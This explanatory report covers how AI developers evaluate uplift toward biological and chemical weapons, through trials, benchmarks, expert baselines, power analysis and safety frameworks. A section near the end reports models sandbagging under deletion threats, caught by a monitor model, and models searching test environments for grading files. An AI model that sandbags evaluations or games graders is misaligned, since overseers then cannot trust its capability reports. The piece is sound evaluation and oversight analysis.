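The footnote does not specify the cohort, but it can hardly be the students alone. A gain of 0.25 points between two groups of 25 is significant only if the standard deviation of individual averages is below about 0.5 points, which would be surprisingly small on a ten-point scale. The experts' gain of 0.88 points would be significant with any standard deviation up to about 1.9.

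### Marcus's criticism

The press mostly found the study reassuring. Anders (2024) called it good news, "sort of", in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*. In February 2024, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued in his newsletter that the results should worry people.

Marcus objected mainly to the Bonferroni correction, which is meant for studies in which researchers test many unrelated hypotheses and report whichever one succeeds. OpenAI began with an obvious question, whether people are more accurate with a language model, and Marcus argued that this needed a single, uncorrected test. He thought the company had made the opposite of the usual mistake, probably by accident, and hidden a result that should have counted as significant.

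Marcus is right that 50 separate tests are a poor way to answer one question, but his remedy goes too far in the other direction unless OpenAI had chosen total accuracy in advance. With five measures and two cohorts, the researchers could have computed ten totals, and the experts' accuracy is the one with the largest reported gain in score. Anyone who picks it after seeing the results should correct for about ten comparisons. Marcus also called for a larger study of experts with one preregistered test, meaning one that the researchers publicly commit to beforehand, and such a study would settle the matter.

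Marcus also pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks. He reasoned that if the model made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 32, the same as five coins all landing tails. The true chance is higher because the same 50 people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include a few unusually good biologists, it would tend to be ahead on every task. He also misread the gain of 0.88 as an average over the five measures, when it is the average gain in accuracy over the five tasks.

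Other parts of his criticism do not depend on statistics. A real group could spend far longer than five hours, work together and learn from its mistakes. A single malicious expert who succeeded could cause a catastrophe. And even if GPT-4 could not help enough, its successor might. These points are sound, although the first also applies to attackers without a language model.

OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly. It had already conceded some of the argument in its original report, where it warned against relying on significance alone and interpreted the results as a sign that research-only GPT-4 may help experts. Walsh, who reviewed the dispute in March 2024, agreed that the results would have been significant without the correction, and stressed that the same differences could have been significant with more participants. Some later accounts omit these qualifications. *The Reality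 of AI and Biorisk* (2024) summarises the study as finding "no statistically significant uplift in threat actor capability". Amazon's Gupta and colleagues describe OpenAI's evaluations as lacking control groups and randomisation, which is wrong for this study.

### What 25 people per group can detect

A test's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. OpenAI acknowledged that its study had enough power to detect only very large effects.

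If each group has *n* people and individual scores have a standard deviation of *σ*, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is *σ*√(2/*n*). An effect is significant if it exceeds *z*<sub>α</sub> standard errors, where *z*<sub>α</sub> depends on the significance level. To pass that mark 80 per cent of the time, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The smallest effect that the test will reliably detect, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

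*d* = (*z*<sub>α</sub> + 0.84) × √(2/*n*).

With 25 people per group, √(2/25) is 0.283. For a single one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, *z*<sub>α</sub> is 1.64, so *d* is about 0.7. Correcting for 50 comparisons raises *z*<sub>α</sub> to 3.09 and *d* to about 1.1. The table also shows how often each test would detect an effect of half a standard deviation, and how many people it would need to do so 80 per cent of the time.

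| Comparisons corrected for | Significance level | Smallest effect detected 80% of the time | Chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 | People per group needed for an effect of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.70 | 55% | 50 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.97 | 21% | 94 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 1.11 | 9% | 124 |

An effect of 0.5 standard deviations is a realistic example. If OpenAI's footnote refers to the experts, their gain in total accuracy must have been at least about 0.47 standard deviations, because a smaller gain would not have been significant even without a correction. If GPT-4's true effect was this large, a test corrected for 50 comparisons would have missed it about nine times out of ten.

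Testing each task separately makes a true gain even harder to detect, because a person's score on one task is noisier than their average over five. Suppose scores on a single task have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the correlation between any two tasks is 0.3. The five-task average then has a standard deviation of 2.5 × √((1 + 4 × 0.3)/5), or about 1.66 points. A true gain of 0.88 points is 0.35 standard deviations on a single task but 0.53 on the average. With 25 people per group, a corrected test on any one task would detect that gain about 3 per cent of the time, compared with about 59 per cent for one uncorrected test on the average.

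OpenAI's data would look very different if it had reported a confidence interval for the gain in accuracy. If the footnote refers to the experts, a 90 per cent interval for their gain would run from just above zero to at most about 1.8 points. OpenAI's summary that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift" is a claim about the upper end of that range. Failing to find a significant difference does not support that claim, and nobody had established whether a gain of 1.8 points would still be mild.

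*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a larger wet-lab trial, designed for about 75 people per group, that still had too little statistical power because fewer participants than expected completed the work.

### Why a tripwire should guard against missed alarms

OpenAI considered missed alarms worse than false ones. A tripwire that misses real dangers gives people false reassurance. OpenAI's own corrected tests carry this risk, because a stricter limit on false positives makes them more likely to miss real effects.

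How much comfort should a tester take from a test that finds nothing? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the evidence by dividing the chance of a clean result if the model is dangerous by the chance of one if it is safe. A ratio close to 1 means that the result is almost worthless. Kaur writes about benchmarks and red-teaming, but the same calculation works for a trial:

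evidence ratio = (1 − power) / (1 − significance level).

Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it raises scores by half a standard deviation, and a tester initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is dangerous. If one uncorrected test with 25 people per group finds nothing, that result is about 0.47 times as likely with a dangerous model as with a safe one (0.45/0.95), so the probability of danger falls to 5 per cent. If the test is corrected for 50 comparisons, the ratio is 0.91 and the probability falls only to about 9 per cent.

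If a missed alarm would be 100 times as harmful as a false one, precautions are worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above about 1 per cent. For a non-significant result to bring the probability below that threshold, a single test at the 5 per cent significance level would need power of about 91 per cent, which takes some 73 people in each group. The starting probability and the ratio of harms are invented, and different values would change the required group size, but under assumptions like these a small trial that finds nothing cannot justify going without precautions.

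Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) turned OpenAI's argument into recommendations in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They want trials to have at least 95 per cent power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They say strict corrections such as Bonferroni's can hide real risks, and ask researchers to report p-values both with and without a correction. They would also require anyone claiming that a model gives no dangerous help to run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a limit chosen beforehand.

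*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), by contrast, sets the significance level for novel causal claims at 0.005, ten times stricter than usual, partly because many published findings in other fields have failed to hold up. The two recommendations suit different decisions. A scientist with a surprising result can wait for somebody to repeat the experiment, whereas a developer has to decide whether to release a model. A false alarm from a tripwire also does relatively little harm, because it only calls for caution and further testing.

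But if all corrections were dropped, 50 tests of even a harmless model would almost always set off at least one alarm, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. It would be better to choose one or two questions in advance and use the available participants to answer those. Adding participants exposes more people to hazardous information, so the security measures that make such a trial acceptable also limit its size, which makes missed alarms more likely.

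*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests basing the sample size on the attacker's persistence rather than on statistical power. If a dedicated attacker has a 1 per cent chance of giving up on the AI system after a recent failure, the group with the model should contain about 100 people, so that the trial has a fair chance of revealing success that occurs only 1 per cent of the time. The chance of seeing at least one such success is about 22 per cent in a group of 25 and 63 per cent in a group of 100. This fits Marcus's worry about the single expert who succeeds, whom a comparison of averages could easily overlook.

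Developers still run small trials. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, asks them to make clear what an uplift trial does and does not have the statistical power to show. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection concludes that neither its own model nor the comparison model gives novices material help with biology. Reflection acknowledges a small sample and an outlier, but the small sample is a reason to withhold that conclusion.

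### How much uplift is dangerous

Even with a perfectly precise result, OpenAI would not have known where to set the tripwire, because it did not know how large an increase in access to information would be dangerous. It expected that threshold to change over time, since better information becomes more useful as laboratories for hire, and other technology for turning instructions into physical products, become easier to obtain.

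OpenAI's December 2023 framework treated meaningfully better help for existing experts as medium risk, and the expert half of the study measured almost exactly that. To use the result, OpenAI would have had to decide whether a gain of 0.88 points out of 10 was meaningful, but the study had no criterion for this. Its researchers called for more work on setting such thresholds in advance.

Later proposals set numerical thresholds. Gupta and colleagues, for example, count an uplift as material only if it is significant after a Bonferroni correction and is at least 10 per cent of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 10 that is 0.9 points, so the experts' gain would have fallen just short even if it had been significant. The 10 per cent rule makes the decision predictable, but the figure is not tied to an attacker's chances of success.

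Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to divide the average score of people with the model by the average score of people without it. They give a ratio of 5 as an example of an effect large enough to matter, and put OpenAI's result at 1.15. But on a ten-point scale, a ratio of 5 is impossible if the internet-only group averages more than 2, so a threshold of 5 might never be reached, however good the model became.

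More importantly, all of these scores measure written answers. Nobody in the study handled biological materials, and OpenAI warned that physical work might be a serious obstacle, especially for people with only a student's experience. If laboratory access and skill are the main obstacle, as OpenAI thought likely, a model could raise scores considerably without making an attack much more likely. A model could also be dangerous without changing the scores, for example by helping someone recognise why an experiment had failed. Walsh therefore thought OpenAI had overstated its result by describing a mild uplift in "biological threat creation accuracy", when the experiment had tested only whether people could find information.

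## 2024 and 2025: question sets scored against experts

Developers cannot repeat a months-long trial with people for each new model, so during 2024 and 2025 they came to rely on written question sets. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on tests of 18 models in seven areas of risk, treats question sets as a substitute for such trials. The question sets give a preliminary idea of the risk and show when a fuller evaluation is worthwhile.

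### From a score to an indicator

Testers need a comparison to interpret a model's score, and most use an expert baseline, which is the score human specialists achieve on the same questions. (In an uplift trial, "baseline" means the resources that people without the model can use.) The testers then choose a threshold, often the expert baseline, and decide what happens when a model reaches it.

ProtocolQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Experts scored 79.0 per cent. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 76.9 per cent when Shanghai AI Lab tested it. If a developer had promised to run a trial with people once a model matched the expert score, this result would not have required one, although the model fell only 2.1 percentage points short.

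The method assumes that a model's score rises and falls with its dangerous ability. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use benchmark scores as proxies for that ability, but judge the evidence in biology too limited to support a numerical threshold.

### The main tests and the latest scores

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests knowledge close to dangerous knowledge. Academics and technical consultants wrote its multiple-choice questions and removed the most sensitive material before publishing them. ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench test troubleshooting. In BioLP-Bench, the model reads a laboratory protocol containing a deliberate mistake and must explain in its own words which error would make the work fail.

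The original version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) had 322 questions about practical problems in virology experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts took portions of it and averaged 22 per cent, while the latest models in May 2026 scored between 55 and 61 per cent. A revised version has 279 questions, 107 of which can be answered without an image.

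OpenAI has also written its own tests. Its long-form questions cover the five stages from ideation to release and require written answers rather than a choice from a list. For its 2025 TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote down procedures from their own laboratory work and added questions about realistic mistakes. OpenAI wanted material that a model could not have memorised from published papers.

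The table compares experts with the best models. The 2025 scores come from Shanghai AI Lab, which tested models available by 10 July of that year. The 2026 scores come from the *Beam Model Technical Report*, in which Reflection compared its model, Beam, with 12 other open-weight models. These scores include results from three newer tests, covering human pathogens, molecular biology and advanced research problems.

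| Test | Questions | Expert baseline | Best score in 2025 | Best score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 1,273 | 60.5% | 87.7% (o4-mini) | – |
| WMDP, chemistry | 408 | 43.3% | 79.4% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 78.2% (GLM-5.3) |
| ProtocolQA | Part of a collection of over 2,400 | 79.0% | 76.9% (DeepSeek-R1) | – |
| BioLP-Bench | 800 | 38.4% | 45.1% (o4-mini) | – |
| VCT, revised, text only | 107 | 21.1% | – | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
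| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | – | 61.0% (Beam) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | – | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | – | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

In 2026 the best open-weight model scored well above the experts on every test that Reflection ran, and all 13 models did so on the human pathogen and molecular biology tests. Small differences between models mean little, because the standard error of a score near 60 per cent on 100 questions is about five points. The top five models on the human pathogen test were within one point of each other.

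The scoring rules partly explain why experts do so badly on some of these tests. A question in the revised VCT presents four to ten statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for selecting all the true ones and none of the false ones. Someone who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of getting credit with four statements and about a 1 in 1,000 chance with ten, compared with 1 in 4 on a four-option multiple-choice question.

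This rule also exaggerates differences in ability. If a question has six statements and a person or model judges each independently with accuracy *q*, the chance of getting the question right is *q*<sup>6</sup>. An expert who is right about 78 per cent of statements gets only about 22 per cent of questions right, while a model that is right about 91 per cent of statements gets about 56 per cent. The model is clearly better, but the gap in knowledge is smaller than the gap in scores.

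### How much an expert baseline can bear

The tests differ in whom they count as experts and which expert score they use for comparison. The WMDP biology baseline comes from two specialists, who had up to a week and no outside resources. BioLP-Bench required at least a bachelor's degree in a relevant field and hands-on laboratory experience, which many graduate students would have. For the human pathogen test, SecureBio gave biologists questions matched to their own specialities and reports that their median score was below 31 per cent. OpenAI set a more demanding mark for TroubleshootingBench, the 80th-percentile expert score.

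Each of these choices affects when a warning triggers. A threshold at the median triggers it earlier than one at the 80th percentile, and a baseline from two people could easily have been several points higher or lower with two others. None of these sources ties its threshold to the amount of skill an attacker would need.

The WMDP baseline also comes from two specialists who answered from memory, without searching, so beating it does not show that a model gives uplift.

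### Chemistry, radiation and nuclear weapons

Public testing on chemical weapons depends heavily on the same 408 WMDP questions, which Shanghai AI Lab used in 2025 and Reflection in 2026. Every model in both comparisons scored above the two experts' 43.3 per cent. Reflection still describes Beam's 62.4 per cent as "limited" capability, because it compares Beam with random guessing and other open-weight models and does not mention the expert score.

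Models do less well at reasoning about toxicity. In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, the best score was 47.7 per cent on questions about chemical toxicity and safety, and 62.9 per cent on predicting whether a molecule is toxic. Safeguards were weaker in chemistry than in biology. Qwen-2.5-72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused 60 per cent of one set of explicitly harmful biology questions but only 1 per cent of the matching chemistry set.

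Much less is public about tests for radiological and nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and a company's staff cannot write realistic questions about it. OpenAI has published results from tests that use only unclassified information, and has acknowledged that this limits its conclusions. Anthropic has worked since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. The agency's specialists test Anthropic's models and keep the detailed results private, so outsiders have no question set, expert baseline or mark to examine.

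In 2024, OpenAI announced a project with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government lab, to study how GPT-4o could help people with biological tasks in a wet lab.

### The UK AI Security Institute's findings

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from several developers, published its findings on biology and chemistry in December 2025. It reported that the best models had overtaken PhD-level experts on open-ended scientific questions and in advice on laboratory problems. According to Hindustan Times, the institute also found that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments.

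These findings are stronger evidence because the Institute does not sell models and does not depend on multiple-choice questions. But a protocol is still a written answer, and it does not show that someone could carry out the work. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told the newspaper that producing a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells.

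### Yellow lines and red lines

Most developers' frameworks leave open which score should count as a warning. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, took a more explicit approach in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of 2025. A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept. A yellow line is an early-warning indicator for a concrete scenario that could lead to that outcome. Together the lines define three zones:

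- In the green zone, a developer can release the model as usual and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, the developer must strengthen its safeguards and control who can use the model.
- In the red zone, the developer must suspend development, release or both until it has reduced the risk.

The framework bases its lines on where people will use the model, who might misuse it and what it can do. For biology, Shanghai AI Lab distinguished four kinds of attacker, from novices with basic equipment at home to organised groups with hundreds of researchers. It relied on an earlier expert assessment that better troubleshooting would help novices, skilled individuals and small groups the most, and larger groups somewhat less.

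The technical report then turned the yellow lines into numbers. It measured "safety scores", so a lower score is worse and a model crosses the line by falling below it. For troubleshooting, the safety score is a model's average error rate on BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA, and the line is the average error rate of human experts:

((100 − 38.4) + (100 − 79.0)) / 2 = 41.3.

By this formula, OpenAI's o4-mini had a safety score of 45.1, the lowest of any model in the report but still above the threshold. Both o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 beat the experts on BioLP-Bench. They stayed above the threshold only because the formula averaged that result with ProtocolQA, on which they did worse than experts. A rule that triggered a warning when a model beat experts on either test would have flagged both models.

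The line for hazardous biological knowledge is harder to interpret because it combines two measures of knowledge with two measures of how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Shanghai AI Lab set the line at the average of four numbers, only the first of which comes from testing people: the experts' error rate on WMDP (39.5), an assumed error rate of 20 on predicting whether a protein is toxic, and a refusal rate of 80 on each of two sets of harmful questions. The result is about 55.

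| Model | WMDP biology score | Toxicity prediction score | Refusals, first set | Refusals, second set | Safety score (line at 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6 | 48.0 | 100 | 74.0 | 63.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.0 | 72.2 | 93.6 | 87.7 | 56.5 |
| o4-mini | 87.7 | 91.0 | 100 | 74.8 | 49.0 |
| Qwen-3-32B, with reasoning | 83.4 | 86.4 | 35.7 | 19.0 | 21.2 |

Applying the formula to all the published scores puts 19 of the 21 model configurations below the line, and Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Sonnet 4 above it. Although o4-mini has the most hazardous knowledge by both measures, it is rated far safer than Qwen-3-32B because it refuses more. The combined score can even rate a less dangerous model as less safe. A model that answered every knowledge question correctly and refused every harmful request would score 50, while one that guessed at every knowledge question and refused nothing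 would score about 31, even though it could give an attacker little useful information.

A combined score may be useful for judging residual risk in a model that a company keeps on its own servers. It makes less sense for open-weight models, which made up 13 of the 18 that Shanghai AI Lab tested, because users can retrain them to stop refusing. That would remove half of the safety score but leave the models' knowledge intact.

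Shanghai AI Lab reported that no model had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. It called its numbers a preliminary reference and recommended detailed threat modelling before anyone used them to set real thresholds. For these two fields, it proposed numerical yellow lines but no numerical red lines. Its 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, covers five areas of risk, which do not include biology or chemistry.

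Concordia AI later worked with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, to adapt the scheme for open-weight models. In the resulting *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) keep the red and yellow lines but argue that open-weight models should trigger a warning at a lower level of ability. Controls on access and use reduce the risk from other models, but for an open-weight model the whole margin of safety has to come from the test before release.

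### Saturation

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. WMDP was close to this point by mid-2025. All 18 models beat the biology experts, even Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer and scored 71.6 per cent. The best chemistry score in Reflection's comparison, 78.2 per cent, was slightly lower than the best in Shanghai AI Lab's comparison over a year earlier. The best models may already answer nearly all the answerable questions correctly, but the score may also be lower because Reflection's method gave models no chance to reason before choosing an answer.

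An alarm threshold stops being informative once every new model exceeds it, which can happen long before the test itself stops distinguishing between models. The best VCT score is about 60 per cent, which leaves plenty of room for better models to score higher, but models have already passed the expert threshold. The developer can act on the alarm, look for a harder test, or raise the threshold.

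Harder tests may not stay useful for long either. World-Class Biology consists of research questions that require rare expertise, and PhD-level biologists averaged less than 14 per cent. Reflection used the February 2026 version, and that November it reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored more than three times the biologists' average.

### Weak elicitation

A low score can reflect a badly run test. Shanghai AI Lab tested several models that can reason at length before they answer, with this feature on and off. Turning it on raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on ProtocolQA from 63.0 to 73.2 per cent and the small model Qwen-3-8B's from 29.6 to 52.8 per cent, although each model's underlying knowledge was the same both times.

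Turning reasoning on lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safety score for troubleshooting by about six points. o4-mini was less than four points from the yellow line, so an effect of that size could decide whether a model triggers a warning. Shanghai AI Lab had made little effort to draw out the models' full ability, and it acknowledged that with moderate or strong elicitation they might already have crossed the line. Four of its background question sets assumed access to databases or other software, but the lab gave the models no tools. On one of those sets, o4-mini scored 28.1 per cent against an expert baseline of 75.0.

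Some results are strange enough to suggest a problem with the test. Llama 3.1 405B scored 18.6 per cent on questions about finding facts in scientific papers, while the 8B model from the same family, about a fiftieth of its size, scored 35.2 per cent. The larger model may have scored lower because it chose "insufficient information" more often, which would be a sensible answer for a model that could not open the papers. It probably has no less knowledge than the smaller model.

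The instructions for three of Reflection's tests used a dollar sign in the placeholder for the answer, and some models copied it into their replies. Reflection noticed and removed the sign. Otherwise, the marking software would have treated those answers as missing. Testers worried about missed alarms should therefore read a sample of failed answers before believing a low score.

### Refusals counted as inability

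Scoring software that marks refusals as wrong answers can understate a model's ability. A model that could correctly answer 60 per cent of the human pathogen test but refused half the questions at random would score about 30 per cent, just below the expert reference score of 31 per cent.

Testers can correct for this if they count refusals separately. If a model has accuracy *a* and refusal rate *r*, its accuracy on the questions it answered is *a*/(1 − *r*). Reflection counted refusals separately for World-Class Biology, where Beam scored 37.9 per cent and refused 4.9 per cent of questions, so its corrected accuracy was 39.8 per cent. Reflection did not separate refusals from wrong answers for the VCT, the human pathogen test or the molecular biology test.

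The correction assumes that the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered, but the refused questions could be the ones it would have answered best. Testing a version that rarely refuses, such as OpenAI's research-only GPT-4, largely avoids the problem. For an open-weight model, this test is also more realistic, because Tse and colleagues expect malicious users to remove the safeguards.

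### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. In the worst case, it would deliberately give wrong answers, which researchers call sandbagging. Reflection tried to provoke this by telling models that advanced knowledge would lead to their deletion. A second model that monitored Beam's output detected sandbagging with high accuracy. GLM-5.3-Flash sandbagged too rarely for the researchers to measure detection.

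That experiment gave the models a reason to hide their ability, and it is not evidence that any model did so in the biology tests. But models do detect when they are being tested. In a separate set of computer-based biological design tasks, several models wrote about how the grader would probably score them, and Beam and another model searched the test environment for files about grading. The searches found nothing useful, and Reflection saw no consistent link between this behaviour and the models' scores.

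Reflection also counted how often Beam wrote that it was in a test. The rate in most of its safety tests was similar to the rate in ordinary conversations, which is mildly reassuring. However, Reflection acknowledges that a model can recognise a test without writing so. The comparison also used tests of harmful requests, not the biology question sets. Monitoring can therefore catch a model that writes down what it is doing, but can't confirm that a low score reflects the model's real ability.

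### Does exam skill translate into real help?

Even if testers avoid all these problems, a model that does well in an exam may not help anyone make a weapon. Shanghai AI Lab raises this objection to its own results, noting that GPT-4 could answer 60 to 75 per cent of WMDP questions, while earlier studies had found that a range of models gave no significant uplift over using the internet. But those studies include the RAND and OpenAI trials, which were too small to rule out a moderate uplift.

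Hindustan Times reports a study by Scale AI in which novices who took the VCT with the help of language models scored 28 per cent. The latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own. Even allowing for differences between the models, the novices seem not to have benefited from much of the models' skill. One possible reason, according to Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied the Soviet and American bioweapons programmes, is that people who need a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad.

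The same figures also give some reason for concern, because 28 per cent is higher than the experts' average of 22 per cent on portions of the test. An attacker who accepted the model's answers would do about as well on this exam as the model does. The exam does not show what the attacker could achieve in a laboratory, and in a later controlled trial novices with models did no better there than novices with the internet.

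Defenders of question sets can accept these objections and still use low scores to rule out danger, as METR proposed. A model that cannot identify why a simple experiment failed will probably not guide a novice through a difficult one. This argument works only if the danger depends on the tested skill and the low score reflects a real lack of ability. In practice, the first condition is less likely to hold, because a model could fail at troubleshooting and still help an experienced biologist with planning.

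A made-up example shows how much the argument depends on how well models already score on the test. Suppose a new model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. While the test is still hard, 95 per cent of dangerous models and 30 per cent of harmless ones reach the expert mark. Once the test is saturated, 99 per cent of dangerous models and 98 per cent of harmless ones reach it.

| | Chance of danger after a score below the mark | Chance of danger after a score above the mark |
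|---|---|---|
| While the test is hard | 0.8% | 26% |
| After saturation | 5.3% | 10.1% |

As long as the test is hard for models, a low score is very reassuring and a high score is a reason to investigate. Once the test is saturated, even harmless models score high, so a high score is almost no use to the developer. A low score is then rare, and less reassuring because a fault in the test is a likely explanation.

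By 2025 the leading models had beaten experts on several tests, so developers could no longer use those tests to rule out danger. The scores did not prove that the models could help make a weapon, but such results helped persuade several developers to strengthen their safeguards as a precaution.

Question sets can still rule out danger in weaker models if testers choose the right ones. Llama 3.1 8B beat the experts on WMDP, where it only had to recognise correct answers, so a developer who used that test alone would have had to treat this small model as a possible danger. On BioLP-Bench, where it had to find and explain the mistake in a protocol, it scored 2.3 per cent, against 38.4 per cent for the experts. If the developer had also checked that better elicitation did not change this result, it would have been good evidence that the model could not give expert help with failed experiments.

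## 2025: models treated as over the threshold as a precaution

Written tests could no longer show that the leading models were below a capability threshold, so developers had to decide in 2025 how to handle models that might have reached one. Anthropic and OpenAI released such models with the stronger safeguards already in place. Google DeepMind relied on its lower alert thresholds.

### The thresholds in force

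OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as rewritten in April 2025, drops the levels "low" and "medium", which had played no part in the company's decisions, and keeps High and Critical as capability thresholds. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 14 May 2025 had two thresholds for these weapons, CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. Google DeepMind had only one, CBRN uplift level 1. The table follows Google DeepMind's wording of September 2025, as Anterola and colleagues reproduce it.

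| Threshold | Who gets help | To do what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (OpenAI) | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| Critical (OpenAI) | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone with connected equipment | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat or, working alone, make a regulated or novel biological threat from start to finish | No baseline stated |
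| CBRN-3 (Anthropic) | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them | Online resources of 2023 |
| CBRN-4 (Anthropic) | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | Greatly improve their weapons development, for example through novel designs | No baseline stated |
| CBRN uplift level 1 (Google DeepMind) | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios | No baseline in the wording itself |

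The lower thresholds of the three companies describe roughly the same danger, although Anterola and colleagues caution that they agree only in wording. The companies use different baselines. OpenAI's is 2021, before chatbots were in general use, so its comparison counts nearly everything that a language model adds. Anthropic compares what an attacker could do with full access to the model against what the attacker could do with the online resources of 2023, assuming funding, up to a year of work and no specialist knowledge at the start. It admits in a footnote that this comparison is hard to make in practice. Anterola and colleagues record the baseline for Google DeepMind's parallel threshold on cyberattacks as the world "without generative AI".

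The companies also cover different weapons. OpenAI's thresholds apply to biological and chemical weapons, and it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. It prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as the indicator for chemistry too. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold formally covers all four kinds of weapon, but Anthropic's staff tested only for biology and relied on government bodies for the rest.

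OpenAI's new wording raised the threshold in one respect. Under the 2023 framework, a model was "high" if it let an expert develop a novel threat. In the 2025 version, that ability counts as Critical, and only if the threat is "highly dangerous", comparable to the agents that US health authorities rank as most serious. Helping experts with known threats, which had counted as "medium", no longer has a level.

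If a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold, OpenAI must have security controls in place during development and safeguards against misuse before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must stop further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. Reaching CBRN-3 triggers Anthropic's ASL-3 Standard, a set of measures against misuse and theft. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require an ASL-4 Standard, which it had not yet written.

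### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind distinguishes early warnings from the dangerous capabilities themselves more clearly than the other two companies do. Google DeepMind (2024) planned to run its early-warning evaluations often enough to get notice before a model reached a Critical Capability Level. It initially aimed to repeat them after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. Google added a specific alert threshold to these tests in the second version of the framework, which *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* dates to February 2025.

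A model that reaches the alert threshold is officially still below the Critical Capability Level. Google DeepMind (2025) added in September that it applies safeguards as part of ordinary development, before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. It also said that it supplements the early-warning tests with a broader assessment of whether the risk is acceptable.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which Google released in August 2025, reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift level 1. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November and, according to Anterola and colleagues, judged that the model had not reached level 1 itself.

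This arrangement lets a developer report that a model has triggered a warning separately from whether the model is dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI had no such intermediate category for biology in 2025, so when their evidence was mixed, they had to treat the model as either above or below the threshold.

### What Anthropic knew about Claude Opus 4

Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 3.7 far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to release it under its ordinary ASL-2 protections, but noticed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records that after this launch the company decided to give its next, most advanced model, Claude Opus 4, the stronger ASL-3 protections even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them, and expected to need practice in running them. The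 weaker model's results therefore prompted the preparations for the stronger one, much as Shevlane and colleagues had proposed in 2023.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the tests, risks and safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, both released that May. Anthropic tested several versions of each model from different points in training, including versions without safety training, and gave its decision-makers the scores that any version had achieved. One internal team wrote the report on the models' abilities, another criticised it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the decision.

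The main biological tests each had a mark against which Anthropic compared the result.

| Test | Mark | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in a planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant extra risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Two long virology tasks | Danger ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
| Knowledge of biological weapons, 33 questions | Better than experts on at least 27 | 17 | 17 |
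| Virology Capabilities Test, with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Four tests of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Approaching human level |
| Getting past the checks on DNA orders | One complete success | None | None |

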